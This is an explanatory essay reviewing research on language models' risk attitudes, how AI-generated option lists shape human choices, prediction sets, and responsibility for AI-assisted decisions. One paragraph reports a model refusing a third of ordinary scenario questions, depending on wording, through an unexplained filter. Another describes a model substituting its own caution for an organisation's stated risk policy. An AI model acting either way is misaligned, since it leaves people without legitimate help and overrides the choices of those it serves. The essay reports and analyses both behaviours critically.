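A model may take a risky action because its estimate of the danger is low or because its tolerance for danger is high. To separate the two, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, collected danger ratings as well as decisions from six language models and 100 people in three simulated tasks. Participants flew a drone across a grid in a hidden wind, assigned an urgency level to a patient whose vital signs kept changing, and divided money among investments with low, medium and high volatility. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five categories from most cautious to most aggressive.

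For each model and task, the researchers then fitted a curve that gives the expected decision at every level of perceived danger. They measured risk attitude by the curve's average height, which falls between 1 and 5. If two models rate a patient's danger at 70 and one assigns a more urgent level of care, that model is more cautious, whether or not 70 is the right rating.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks, from most cautious to most aggressive: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive of all with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. In repeated triage trials with similar danger ratings, Grok 4 made its most common decision only 66% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 made the same decision every time.

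The perfect agreement depends on leaving Grok 4 out. With it included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others is only 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Dropping a model after seeing that it doesn't fit makes the finding look stronger than it is. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because if the orders were random, the chance of some five of the six models ranking in the same order in all three tasks would be at most about 1 in 2,400.

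The models' risk attitudes also covered a narrower range than those of the 100 people, who went from very cautious to very aggressive. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback averages out people's differences, but they did not test this. Six models would tend to cover a narrower range than 100 people even if both came from the same distribution. The people also had at most 15 minutes for each task, which may have made their scores noisier and exaggerated the differences between them. If the narrow range is real, an organisation that switches to another supplier's model may see a smaller change in risk attitude than if it changed staff.

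### What three tasks cannot show

The drone task is the weakest of the three. The models rated the danger after the flight, when they could see a summary of their collisions, so reckless flying could have raised the rating. The measure of caution also counts moves up or down as corrections for the wind, even though the wind pushed the drone left or right, along the same line as its route to the goal. A model that moved up or down may have been avoiding a wall. This might partly explain Grok 4's strange result, though it would not explain why the other five models kept their order.

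A ranking also does not show whether any of the models is too cautious, since even the most aggressive of the six could be more careful than a hospital would like. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks cannot represent every decision a model might face, and that their data do not explain where the attitudes come from. The tasks also required the models to act, not to list options for someone else. A model that invests cautiously might still offer a client an aggressive portfolio as one of four options.

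The order of models from cautious to bold may change from one version to the next. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six newer models play poker, first against copies of themselves and then against each other. They recorded how often each model chose to put money into a hand and how often it raised early. GPT-5.4 was the most aggressive, entering about 45% of hands against copies of itself, compared with 18–23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The GPT model was again at the bold end, but Gemini was now the most cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in the middle, although its predecessor had been the most cautious of the five consistent models.

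Most models kept their style when they played against the others, but GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious. When the researchers raised the cost of entering a hand, Claude cut back the most and Gemini hardly changed. But poker results can't separate how much risk a model perceives from how it acts on that risk. A model may play many hands because it tolerates risk, because it overrates its cards, or because it expects its opponents to fold.

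### Newer models mostly follow the arithmetic

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. In the basic version, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing. The researchers varied the sure amount to find where each model switched to the gamble. A model that only compares expected values is indifferent at 10 tokens, and a risk-averse one accepts a sure amount below 10.

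GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro were close to risk-neutral in most of the tests. These newer models tend to calculate the expected value and act on it. Older models usually calculated it too, but were more likely to let details of the story outweigh it. For the four options above, a newer model would presumably recommend C if someone told it to count a disaster as a loss of 150, and A if the figure were 400. The model's own risk attitude then matters less than who supplies the figure, and the model may ignore a harm that nobody has quantified.

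Claude Opus 5, by contrast, was strongly risk-averse in 6 of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, it managed a pension fund for teachers and preferred a certain return of 6% to an even chance of 12% or 2%. It calculated that the gamble had the higher average return, but argued that retired teachers could not absorb a shortfall. (GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also risk-averse in this scenario, but in almost no others.) A model that reasons this way might notice a harm that the organisation left out of its calculations, but it might also replace the organisation's policy with its own. Opus 5's choices were also less stable than those of the other three leading models in the same test. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved its switching point by about 1.5 tokens and did not move theirs.

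Caution also increased with the stakes, so testing a model only with small sums would not show how cautious it is with large ones. As the gamble's expected value rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to accepting about 8% less than the expected value, and Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from accepting about 5% less to about 15% less. Some models were also more cautious when deciding for a person than for themselves. Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.8 when choosing for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction. A model like Kimi K3 may build in a margin of safety for the official, who then adds another.

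Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. It refused 33% of requests in scenarios about human affairs, such as medicine and farming. The refusals seem to depend more on wording than on risk. In one scenario, about how many decisions an AI may make without review, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when the prompt described the sure option first. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reasons, so an official who got no options from such a system could not tell whether the options were dangerous or the request was badly phrased.

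Every gamble in this study had even odds, while the options in the example have a small chance of catastrophe. People treat small probabilities differently from even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues say that models may too. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how a model would treat an 8% chance of catastrophe.

### How training and prompts change risk preferences

Training can make a model much more cautious. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) further trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be harmless, helpful and honest. The original model mostly gave risk-neutral answers. After training on all three qualities, 98% of its answers were risk-averse, it put less money into risky assets, and instructions to love risk did not easily change this. The researchers also used the models to predict companies' investment from what managers said on earnings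 calls. The average score fell from 0.124 to 0.001, so the fully trained model forecast almost no growth in investment for any company. Here caution affected the model's estimates as well as its choices, much like the doubled risks in the example.

That model is old and tiny by current standards. Several newer models are nearly risk-neutral even though they have presumably had far more safety training, so such training doesn't inevitably make a model cautious. Its effect may depend on which answers the developer rewards, and outsiders rarely know what those are.

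Prompts also change a model's risk preferences, though crudely. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small open models a questionnaire that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 23 with a neutral prompt, 45 with an aggressive one and 16 with a cautious one. But the models did not learn to match a specific level of risk aversion from up to 40 example choices in the prompt. Further training on such examples worked much better, and with the best method 85–98% of new choices matched the target. Even then, the effect was mostly limited to financial risk.

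If larger models respond to prompts in the same way, the official's attitude to risk can shape the list of options before the official sees it. An official who asks for "safe, defensible options" may get A and B, choose A, and take the absence of bolder options as confirmation of that choice.

### When two attitudes compound or offset each other

Slight caution in the generator and in the official can combine to change a decision that neither would have changed alone. A mildly defensive official who counts a disaster as 200 still chooses C when the figures are accurate. If the generator overstates every risk by half, an official who counts a disaster as 150 still chooses C. But the mildly defensive official, given the same inflated figures, values B at 8 and C at 6 and so chooses B, which loses the organisation 4.

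The effects of two cautious attitudes don't always add up. The official who counts a disaster as 400 picks A whether or not the generator drops C and D, so the 5% cut-off does no additional harm. Removing the cut-off would help the organisation only if the official's incentives also changed.

A cautious risk attitude and a bold one can offset each other. An official who expects to have left before anything goes wrong might count a disaster as only 50 and choose option D, worth 12 to the organisation, from the full list. With the 5% cut-off, this official chooses B, worth 14. The cut-off improves the result even though it is stricter than the organisation's preferences justify.

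A bold list can also offset an official's timidity, but less reliably. Suppose the generator shows only C and D. The official who counts a disaster as 400 dislikes both and refuses them if possible, so the organisation gets nothing, which is worse than the 8.5 from A. If the official has to pick one, or if refusing would hurt the official more than the 2 points lost by choosing C, the official takes C, which is the organisation's favourite option.

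Someone who sees only the final choice cannot tell these cases apart. B, for example, could come about in any of the following ways.

| The official's loss from a disaster | What the generator did | Final choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150, the same as the organisation's | Dropped everything above 5% | B |
| 200 | Showed all four options but overstated the risks by half | B |
| 300 | Showed all four options accurately | B |

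The organisation should remove the cut-off in the first case and correct the estimates in the second. In the third, it should look at how it treats officials whose decisions turn out badly.

*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models a closely related problem, in which an adviser has a fixed order of preference but may overlook some of the options, and nobody else can see which ones. The adviser's choice from a single list reveals almost nothing about its preferences, because the adviser may not have considered the options it didn't choose. Even an adviser whose recommendations always suit the client may have different preferences from the client's.

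Comparing choices from different lists helps if we assume that an adviser who notices an option on a short list also notices it on a longer list that contains the short one. In the example, treat the AI and the official together as the adviser, and suppose they choose B when all four options are feasible and C when only C and D are. The second choice shows that the generator can propose C. By the assumption, it also proposed C when all four were feasible, so the official must have seen C and preferred B. This rules out the silent cut-off but does not distinguish inflated estimates from a defensive official. To do that, the organisation would have to check the estimates against actual outcomes in similar cases. An organisation can run such comparisons on invented cases, but a real decision usually happens once, with one list.

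### Stating the risk limit as an input

A more direct remedy is for the institution to decide how much risk it accepts and include that in the generator's input, where others can read and dispute it. The simplest version is a maximum probability of disaster. A limit of 10% would remove D and keep C, but it ignores benefits. It would also exclude a fifth option with a benefit of 100 and a 12% chance of disaster, which would be worth 82 to the organisation, over four times as much as C. Stating the loss from a disaster instead avoids this problem, although a hospital may be reluctant to publish how many successful treatments it considers worth one death.

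The generator also has to follow the input. Example choices failed in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that an organisation should not rely on a language model to infer a precise limit from past decisions. Stating consequences explicitly may work better. Mikaelson and colleagues found that rephrasing the prompt barely changed the models' choices when a scenario stated what would happen below some threshold, such as the closure of a bridge, but the choices were much less stable when a bad outcome was just a lower number. Developers may eventually let users set the level of risk directly. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model that takes a target level of risk as an input each time someone uses it, whereas an earlier method fixed the level during training. For a simple limit, ordinary software can filter the options after the model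 has estimated their risks, and can keep a list of those it removed.

The risk estimates are then the weak point. If the limit is 10% and the model overstates C's 8% risk by half, C appears to have a 12% risk and is excluded under a rule that the institution approved. If the model understates the risk, dangerous options can pass. For routine decisions, the institution can compare past estimates with outcomes, but for a new drug or a rare kind of accident there may be no outcomes to compare.

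Uncertainty about the size of the loss may matter less than it seems. In the example, C is the best option for any loss between 75 and 250, so a board that cannot agree on 150 may still agree on C. The result is more sensitive to C's probability of disaster. B is better if that probability is above about 10.7% instead of 8%. Suppose the experts can say only that it lies between 4% and 20%. C is then worth anywhere from 0 to 24. A 10% limit keeps C on the list if it applies to the lowest estimate, but excludes C if it applies to the highest estimate or the middle of the range, 12%. The institution therefore has to say which estimate the limit applies to, or the developer will decide.

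Even a well-chosen limit affects only the list of options. An official who counts a disaster as 400 will still choose A from A, B and C unless superiors accept the limit as a defence.

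## How people choose from an AI-generated set of options

Which option an official picks from a list depends on the list itself as well as the official's attitude to risk. Suppose a hospital manager wants more knee operations and asks an AI system for plans. Plan A, weekend sessions, costs $1 million and adds 200 operations a year. Plan B, a second surgical team, costs $2 million and adds 350. A is cheaper per operation and B treats more people, so a reasonable manager could choose either. The choice may depend on what else the software shows and how it arranges the screen.

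### Defaults, order and neighbouring options

A *default* is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. If the software has already ticked plan A, keeping it takes no effort, and the manager may read the tick as a recommendation. Leaving a default alone can also feel safer than changing it, because changing it is the manager's own act. An AI action that proceeds unless a person vetoes it is also a default.

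Order matters if people stop reading early. A manager who accepts the first tolerable plan, and finds half of all plans tolerable, will choose the first one 50% of the time and the fourth about 6% of the time. But people don't always choose like this. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) asked 348 people to pick 10–15 items each from catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Some people saw the items in random order, and others saw them sorted by ChatGPT, with or without information about the person. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were. This is weak evidence about a short list in a busy hospital, since the participants could browse freely and pick many items. The researchers also didn't report whether items near the top were picked more often, which is the usual sign of an order effect.

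The other options on the list can also affect the choice between A and B. Suppose the AI adds a plan to hire an agency team, which costs $2.2 million and adds 330 operations. This plan is worse than B on both measures, but it adds more operations than A. Including an option like this tends to make people more likely to choose B, perhaps because they can easily justify B as better than the agency plan. This is called the *decoy effect*. A manager with settled preferences between A and B would ignore the agency plan.

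Suppose the AI instead adds plan C, a new operating theatre that costs $4 million and adds 500 operations. B is now in the middle on both cost and number of operations. The *compromise effect* is people's tendency to choose an option more often when it is in the middle of the range, even though the option itself has not changed.

A human adviser might add a decoy on purpose, but a language model could also add one by accident. For instance, if someone asks for three plans and the model can produce only two good ones, the third could be a slightly worse version of one of the others.

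### Why the middle is easy to defend

A manager who has to justify the decision has an extra reason to choose B. Critics can object that A provides 300 fewer operations than C, or that C costs $3 million more than A. B provides only 150 fewer operations than C and costs only $1 million more than A. A manager who doesn't know which objection to expect can therefore limit the worst criticism by choosing B.

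Consumer research supports this to some extent. In Itamar Simonson's 1989 experiments, the compromise and decoy effects both tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. But they were choosing consumer products, and a hospital manager often knows what the boss wants. A manager whose boss cares only about the budget can protect themselves best by choosing A. Giving in to superiors was a common kind of defensive decision in the German survey of managers.

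Choosing the middle option can be defensive, but it can also be a sensible response to uncertainty about what the hospital values. However, which option is in the middle depends on the list. In the earlier example, where options A to D run from safest to riskiest, B is in the middle if the generator drops D, and C is in the middle if it drops A. An official who always takes the middle option therefore lets whoever sets the ends of the list decide how much risk to accept.

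### A test with posters

Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, tested whether people prefer the middle of the kind of grid that image generators display. Despite the title, the researchers made the designs by hand to control how much the designs varied. They ranked posters on each of eight themes from very sparse (−3) to very busy (+3). Varied sets had eight posters covering the whole range, two of them at the centre. Sets of similar posters ranged only from −1 to +1. Fifty people aged 18–35 saw both kinds of set, with the posters in random positions, and chose the poster they liked most. In a separate task, they chose the poster that best represented the set.

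| Task | Centre posters chosen, varied sets | Centre posters chosen, similar sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which do you like most? | 56% | 34% |
| Which best represents the set? | 66% | 38% |

Two of the eight posters counted as the centre, so random choice would land there 25% of the time. Chen and Jiao conclude that a more varied set makes people more likely to choose from the centre. They suggest that people automatically form an average impression of the whole grid and judge each poster against it, though they accept that the compromise effect may also contribute.

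The gap between the two kinds of set is hard to interpret, however. The similar sets had four posters at the centre position, but the researchers counted only two of them. If people liked all four equally, the other two would have received half the votes for the centre. Even the 56% might show only that people like moderately busy posters. To test this, researchers could show posters from 0 to +6, which would move a poster from the middle of the range to one end. If people still chose that poster, its position would not explain their choice.

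A poster is also a long way from a medical or military decision. Nobody had to defend a choice, and no option was dangerous.

### An option that the AI adds

AI can also suggest options that people had not considered. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, asked 192 Americans aged 18–28 to name an important decision they were unsure about and the two options they were weighing, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Some then talked to simulations of themselves 30 years older, with an aged face and a copy of their voice. Each simulation represented a future in which they had chosen one of the options.

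In one group, 40 people each met three future selves, one for each of their two original options and one for an option C that a language model had generated from their goals and values. For someone torn between medicine and engineering, option C might be to become a professor of bioengineering. Afterwards, eight of the 40 (20%) preferred option C. In a control group of 37 people who thought about the decision without AI, one (2.7%) preferred an alternative to their original two options.

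Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe this as a sevenfold increase. Four in five of those who saw option C still chose something else, so the increase doesn't mean that people preferred the AI's idea to their own. The control group never saw an option C, so the experiment can't separate the appeal of the idea from that of the talking avatar, or show whether a friend's suggestion would have had the same effect. The numbers are also small. The reported p-value of 0.019 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.03.

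The researchers designed the avatars to show how each path could turn out well. In a group that met future selves for both of their own options, 34.2% switched preference, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Talking with these avatars for seven to ten minutes therefore changed quite a few minds, even without adding a new option. These decisions mattered to the participants, unlike the choice of a poster, but the researchers measured only what people said they would do.

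### When many people use the same agent

If an AI agent removes options before anyone sees them, its users might all end up with similar choices. Matz and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which the agent made the choice itself. They first used the Facebook records of 1,000 Americans. For each person, GPT-4o chose 50 times between two pages that the person already followed, either with no information about the person or with a profile. They compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. In the experiment with films, books and podcasts, agents chose from the same catalogues as the 348 participants, who made 12,097 choices in total.

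The table shows, in standard deviations, how the agents' choices differed from the human ones. "Unusual" means unpopular with other people. Psychological variety roughly measures how much the chosen items differ in the kinds of people they appeal to.

| Agent | How unusual | Variety of topics | Psychological variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic, Facebook pages | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Personalised, Facebook pages | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
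| Generic, films, books and podcasts | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Personalised, films, books and podcasts | +0.74 | about 0 | −0.18 |

The generic agent chose more popular items than people did in both studies, and the difference was very large in the second. In that study, it also made each person's selection more varied. The personalised agent chose less popular items than people did, but from a narrower psychological range. Whether AI reduced the diversity of choices therefore depended on the agent and on how diversity was measured.

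The generic agent's result is the more worrying one for institutions. If a hundred hospitals ask the same model for plans without giving it much local detail, they may all get the same popular ideas, and no hospital could tell this from its own list. This extrapolates from films to hospitals, and from agents that choose to agents that suggest. Matz and colleagues also found that the agents made less unusual and less varied choices when they picked items one at a time instead of all together, so asking for a whole list at once may be better.

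### Prediction sets

All these lists leave out some options, and none gives the chance that the best answer is missing. A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers with a stated error rate, which is the chance that the right answer is not on the list. The usual way to build one is *conformal prediction*, which uses past cases with known answers to decide how unlikely an answer must be before the system drops it.

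Suppose a hospital has software that gives a probability for each possible cause of a patient's breathlessness. The hospital takes nine past patients whose diagnosis it now knows and looks up the probability that the software gave to the correct one:

95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%.

Each patient's score is 1 minus that probability, so a high score means that the software gave the correct answer a low probability. The scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.

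If there are *m* past cases and the hospital accepts an error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (*m* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest score. With nine past cases and an error rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. The list for a new patient therefore includes every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.70, or a probability of at least 30%.

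This works because the new patient's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. It has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, in which case the right diagnosis is on the list.

Suppose the software estimates that a new patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, 35% of heart failure, 12% of a blood clot in the lung and 3% of something else.

| Error rate | Cut-off score | Lowest probability on the list | What the doctor sees |
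| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.55 | 45% | Pneumonia |
| 20% | 0.70 | 30% | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| 10% | 0.90 | 10% | Pneumonia, heart failure, blood clot |

A lower error rate gives a longer list, which is less likely to miss the right diagnosis but leaves the doctor more options to consider. The length also depends on the patient. If the software gave pneumonia a 92% probability, the list would contain only pneumonia at any of these error rates.

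The stated error rate is an average over many patients and many possible sets of past cases, so a hospital would want far more than nine past cases. It is based on the assumption that new patients resemble past ones, and may be wrong if the hospital starts to serve a different population. The error rate for a single illness can also be much higher. If 5% of breathless patients have a blood clot, the system could leave clots off the list for all of them and still have an overall error rate of 5%.

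It also doesn't take into account how bad each mistake is. At an error rate of 20%, the options shown to the doctor leave out the clot, although it has a 12% probability. A doctor with a 1% threshold for ordering a scan, as in the earlier tumour example, would want to check for it. The hospital may have chosen 20% as a technical setting, but here it prevents the doctor from applying their own risk threshold.

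### Forced choice or permission to leave the list

The designer of a prediction set also has to decide whether people may choose an answer outside it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared the two rules in a study with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers. Participants identified the object in a distorted photograph from 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. The strict rule required them to choose from the set, while the lenient rule also let them select "Other" and then pick any category. People without help were right 76.0% of the time, and the software's first choice was right 84.8% of the time.

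For every useful setting of the error rate, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the AI's options than when they could also select "Other". This is surprising because people restricted to the AI's options are always wrong when the right answer is missing, while people with an "Other" button can still find it.

But the "Other" button also lets people reject a list that contains the right category. Suppose the right category is on the list for 90 of 100 photographs. For the remaining 10, people choose "Other" five times and find the right answer three times. They also choose "Other" for nine of the 90 photographs whose lists include the right category. All nine of those answers are wrong, and people would have got seven of them right by choosing from the list. The button therefore adds three correct answers and loses seven. To benefit from it, people need to be good at telling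 when the right category is missing.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the error rate at which people gave the most correct answers, rather than fixing it in advance, because a list that is too short often omits the right answer and one that is too long gives little help. They assumed that someone who finds the right answer on a long list would also have found it on a shorter list that contained it. This saved a lot of testing, since each answer then gives information about many possible lists. The assumption can't be checked directly, because someone who has already answered a question can't come to it fresh with a different list, but on average people did better with shorter lists unless the photographs were easy.

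These results don't justify denying doctors an "Other" button. The software was better than the participants at the task, and both saw the same photograph, whereas a doctor may know something the software doesn't, such as what the patient said on the way out of the room. All errors in the photograph task were also equally bad, unlike medical errors. Under the strict rule, a doctor who can see that every treatment on a list is wrong for the patient would have to order one anyway. The rule may also be hard to reconcile with the EU's AI Act, which requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard the output.

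A hospital could test this by letting its doctors choose options that the AI didn't list and recording how often those choices turn out to be right. It would need to count serious mistakes more heavily than trivial ones, because a few choices that save lives could justify many wrong ones that only waste time.

### Narrowing the options at every step

Many decisions come in sequences, where each action changes what is possible next. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) studied such decisions with a game in which a fire spreads through a forest on a 10-by-10 grid. Each turn, the player puts out one burning square. The 1,600 participants played ten games each.

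An AI agent trained on the game scored every burning square, and players could choose only squares that scored close enough to the best one. A single setting between 0 and 1 controlled how close the score had to be. At 0, players in effect had to follow the AI, and at 1 they could choose any burning square. The system also raised the scores of the lower-ranked squares by a small random amount, which made it easier to search for the best setting. This list has no stated error rate, unlike a prediction set, because it depends only on the AI's score for each move.

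Players did best with fairly short lists that usually left some choice, at a setting of around 0.1. Their reward, which fell with each square that caught fire, was 29.65% better than that of people playing without help and 2.31% better than that of the AI playing alone. The players must therefore have contributed something when they chose among moves that the AI rated nearly equal.

That contribution was small, and the 2.31% may be slightly too high because the researchers tested dozens of settings and picked the best one using the same players. They argue that their method can't do worse on average than the person or the AI alone, since the search for the best setting includes both of these extremes. This holds only if the search finds the right setting and conditions then stay the same. A new version of the AI or a less experienced group of users could need a different setting.

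Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy task. They hope the method will help when people have information the AI lacks, such as a doctor's conversations with patients, but the players apparently had no such information about the fire. If a real fire commander knew that one square contained a school and the AI didn't, the best move might not be on the AI's list. Another turn would not necessarily help, because the school could burn in the meantime.

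### Whether selecting from a list is choosing

A list of AI-generated options can improve decisions and still leave the person with less of a choice than it seems. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that a person can select an option without *opting*, a term from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Opting means making a decision that will change who you are and that you can't easily undo, while aware of the life you are giving up. Ullmann-Margalit contrasts this with *drifting*, which is taking a series of small steps without noticing that they add up to a commitment.

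Ji starts from the fact that people often don't know what they want when they begin a big decision. A student considering computer science, for example, is still working out what kind of life would be worth having. If an AI system ranks careers by expected success, it has already answered part of that question by assuming a definition of success. The student may then choose freely from the list and feel in control, but has drifted into a future that somebody else described. A longer list wouldn't solve this if every item relied on the same idea of success. Better predictions wouldn't solve it either, because the student can't learn from a salary forecast what it will be like to become the person who earns that salary.

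One defence of AI-generated shortlists is that every adviser narrows the options, and that few people could decide otherwise. A lawyer mentions two or three ways to settle a case, a school counsellor suggests a few universities, and New Jersey's judiciary set out six outcomes for bail hearings without any help from AI. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models the trade-off involved in shopping. A longer list is more likely to include something the customer wants but takes more effort to search, and a customer who explains their preferences well can often manage with a shorter one. For example, if a customer leaves three features unspecified and each has two versions, covering every combination takes eight products.

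Ji accepts that teachers, families and institutions inevitably influence what people want, but thinks AI poses a distinctive danger because it compresses many slow, conflicting influences into a single, confidently presented path before the person has had time to test it. A student who hears different things from a parent, a teacher and a friend has to think about why they disagree. Ji believes the risk is greatest for people who have few other advisers and for whom a mistake would have serious consequences.

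This is plausible, but Ji gives no evidence that AI does it more than people do. A domineering parent can also present one path as the only sensible one, and asking a chatbot for five more options is usually easier than asking a parent. The experiment with future selves partly supports both sides. The AI widened people's choice by adding an option they had not listed, but eight of them adopted it after a short talk with an avatar built to make it attractive. Whether those eight were opting or drifting depends on what they did next, such as whether they talked to an actual professor of bioengineering.

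Ji also limits the discussion to people making decisions about their own lives, and explicitly excludes professionals who operate AI systems. The distinction between selecting and choosing still applies in a weaker form to a judge setting bail conditions, even though the judge isn't deciding who to become. A judge who knows why the list has six outcomes, and can say what would justify a seventh, is in a different position from one who knows only which outcome the software highlighted.

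## When the person who chooses is responsible for the outcome

A person who picks an option from an AI's list is usually morally responsible for a bad outcome only if they had control over it and knew what was at stake. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies both conditions to people who oversee an autonomous drone. Overseers are responsible for a crash only if they caused or contributed to it and understand why it happened and how they could have prevented it.

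Suppose a bank's AI system recommends freezing accounts that it flags for fraud, and an employee has to approve each freeze. The employee approves a freeze on an honest customer's account, and she misses a rent payment and loses her flat. The bank records only that the employee clicked "approve".

To have control, the employee needs a real alternative, such as leaving the account open or phoning the customer. If the software offers only "freeze now" and "freeze tonight", the employee can't prevent the harm. The employee also needs the power to refuse, and a "reject" button gives little power to someone who would lose their job for using it. But such pressure usually reduces blame instead of removing it. An employee who knows that the customer is honest, and freezes her account anyway to avoid an argument with a manager, has still done something wrong. Defensive decisions like this one are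 among the clearest cases of moral responsibility, because the person knowingly rejects the option they believe is better.

The employee can't have knowledge without information and the time to use it. A fraud score of 87 out of 100 doesn't show that the suspicious transfer was a deposit for a new flat, and nobody can read three months of transactions in 20 seconds. But an employee who had ten minutes and could have opened the transactions with one click is to blame for not looking. If the bank hid the transactions or allowed only 20 seconds, it is responsible for what the employee didn't know.

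The employee must also be able to make sense of the information. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recommends that anyone who oversees AI in military decisions have knowledge of the field, training and support. It warns that the human check stops being useful once the person treats the AI's suggestion as one they can't challenge. This can happen even when an employee has full formal power to refuse.

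### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*, or harm for which we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible. Such a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so its maker and user cannot predict it and therefore lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. We cannot hold the machine responsible instead unless it is a moral agent, which most philosophers deny.

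*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) notes that Robert Sparrow extended the argument to lethal autonomous weapons. If a weapon selects its own targets and kills civilians, the programmers did not choose those targets and the officer who deployed it did not know it would kill them. Sparrow thought somebody must be answerable for deaths in war, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

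An institution that worries about a responsibility gap may add a human approver so that a person makes the decision. But if the approver cannot check the machine's work, this only provides somebody to blame. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. By taking the blame, the approver protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

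One reply to Matthias is that the people who design, buy and deploy these systems can be held responsible. If tests show that a weapon misidentifies one target in 100, an officer can't predict which strikes will go wrong but can expect about ten mistakes in 1,000. The officer then controls whether to deploy the weapon and knows the likely result. The same is true of a bank executive who knows how often the fraud system is wrong and still gives employees 20 seconds per case. Matthias's argument works only if the machine's behavior is unpredictable overall, not just in each case.

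Some systems may be that unpredictable, for example in conditions that nobody tested. Even then, we can blame someone for taking a gamble with unknown odds. If the developers tested the system thoroughly and the harm still surprised everyone, there may be nobody to blame, as with many accidents. This seems less mysterious than the phrase "responsibility gap" suggests. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) cites Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who argue that we should worry about gaps in control instead.

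Other philosophers accept that the gap exists and look for a kind of responsibility that doesn't depend on fault. *The Accountability Horizon* mentions Goetze, who thinks that people can be vicariously responsible for machines, and Tigard, who emphasises the forward-looking duty to put things right. A bank could accept such a duty by compensating the customer without first finding someone at fault.

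Senior people sometimes do face the consequences, but they may not deserve the blame. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals, after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether this was justified, since such systems produce many false alarms. If 99 of the last 100 warnings had been false, ignoring the next one might have been reasonable.

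Responsibility is also difficult to spread among several people without losing some of it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a theorem by Braham and van Hees about groups that judge options, such as job candidates, on several criteria. If every outcome has somebody responsible for it, and the responsibility is not fragmented, then one person must be determining the group's decision. The theorem isn't about AI, but it suggests that an institution that wants one clearly responsible person may have to let that person really decide.

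### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people have *meaningful human control* over a system if it meets two conditions, which *Human-controllable AI* (2025) summarises. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to human moral reasons. *Tracing* requires that its actions lead back to people who understood what it could do and made the relevant moral judgments when they designed or operated it.

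The bank's fraud system would fail the tracking condition if it kept recommending freezes for tenants who pay deposits, even though everyone at the bank agrees that paying a deposit is no reason to freeze an account. It would fail the tracing condition if the developers assumed the employees would catch its mistakes while the employees assumed the developers had already removed them.

This account builds on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for actions that come from their own way of making decisions, if it responds to reasons. Roughly, this means that the employee would have acted differently if there had been a good reason to. An employee who would have rejected the freeze after seeing the deposit has this kind of control, even if no such case ever comes up, but one who approves everything does not.

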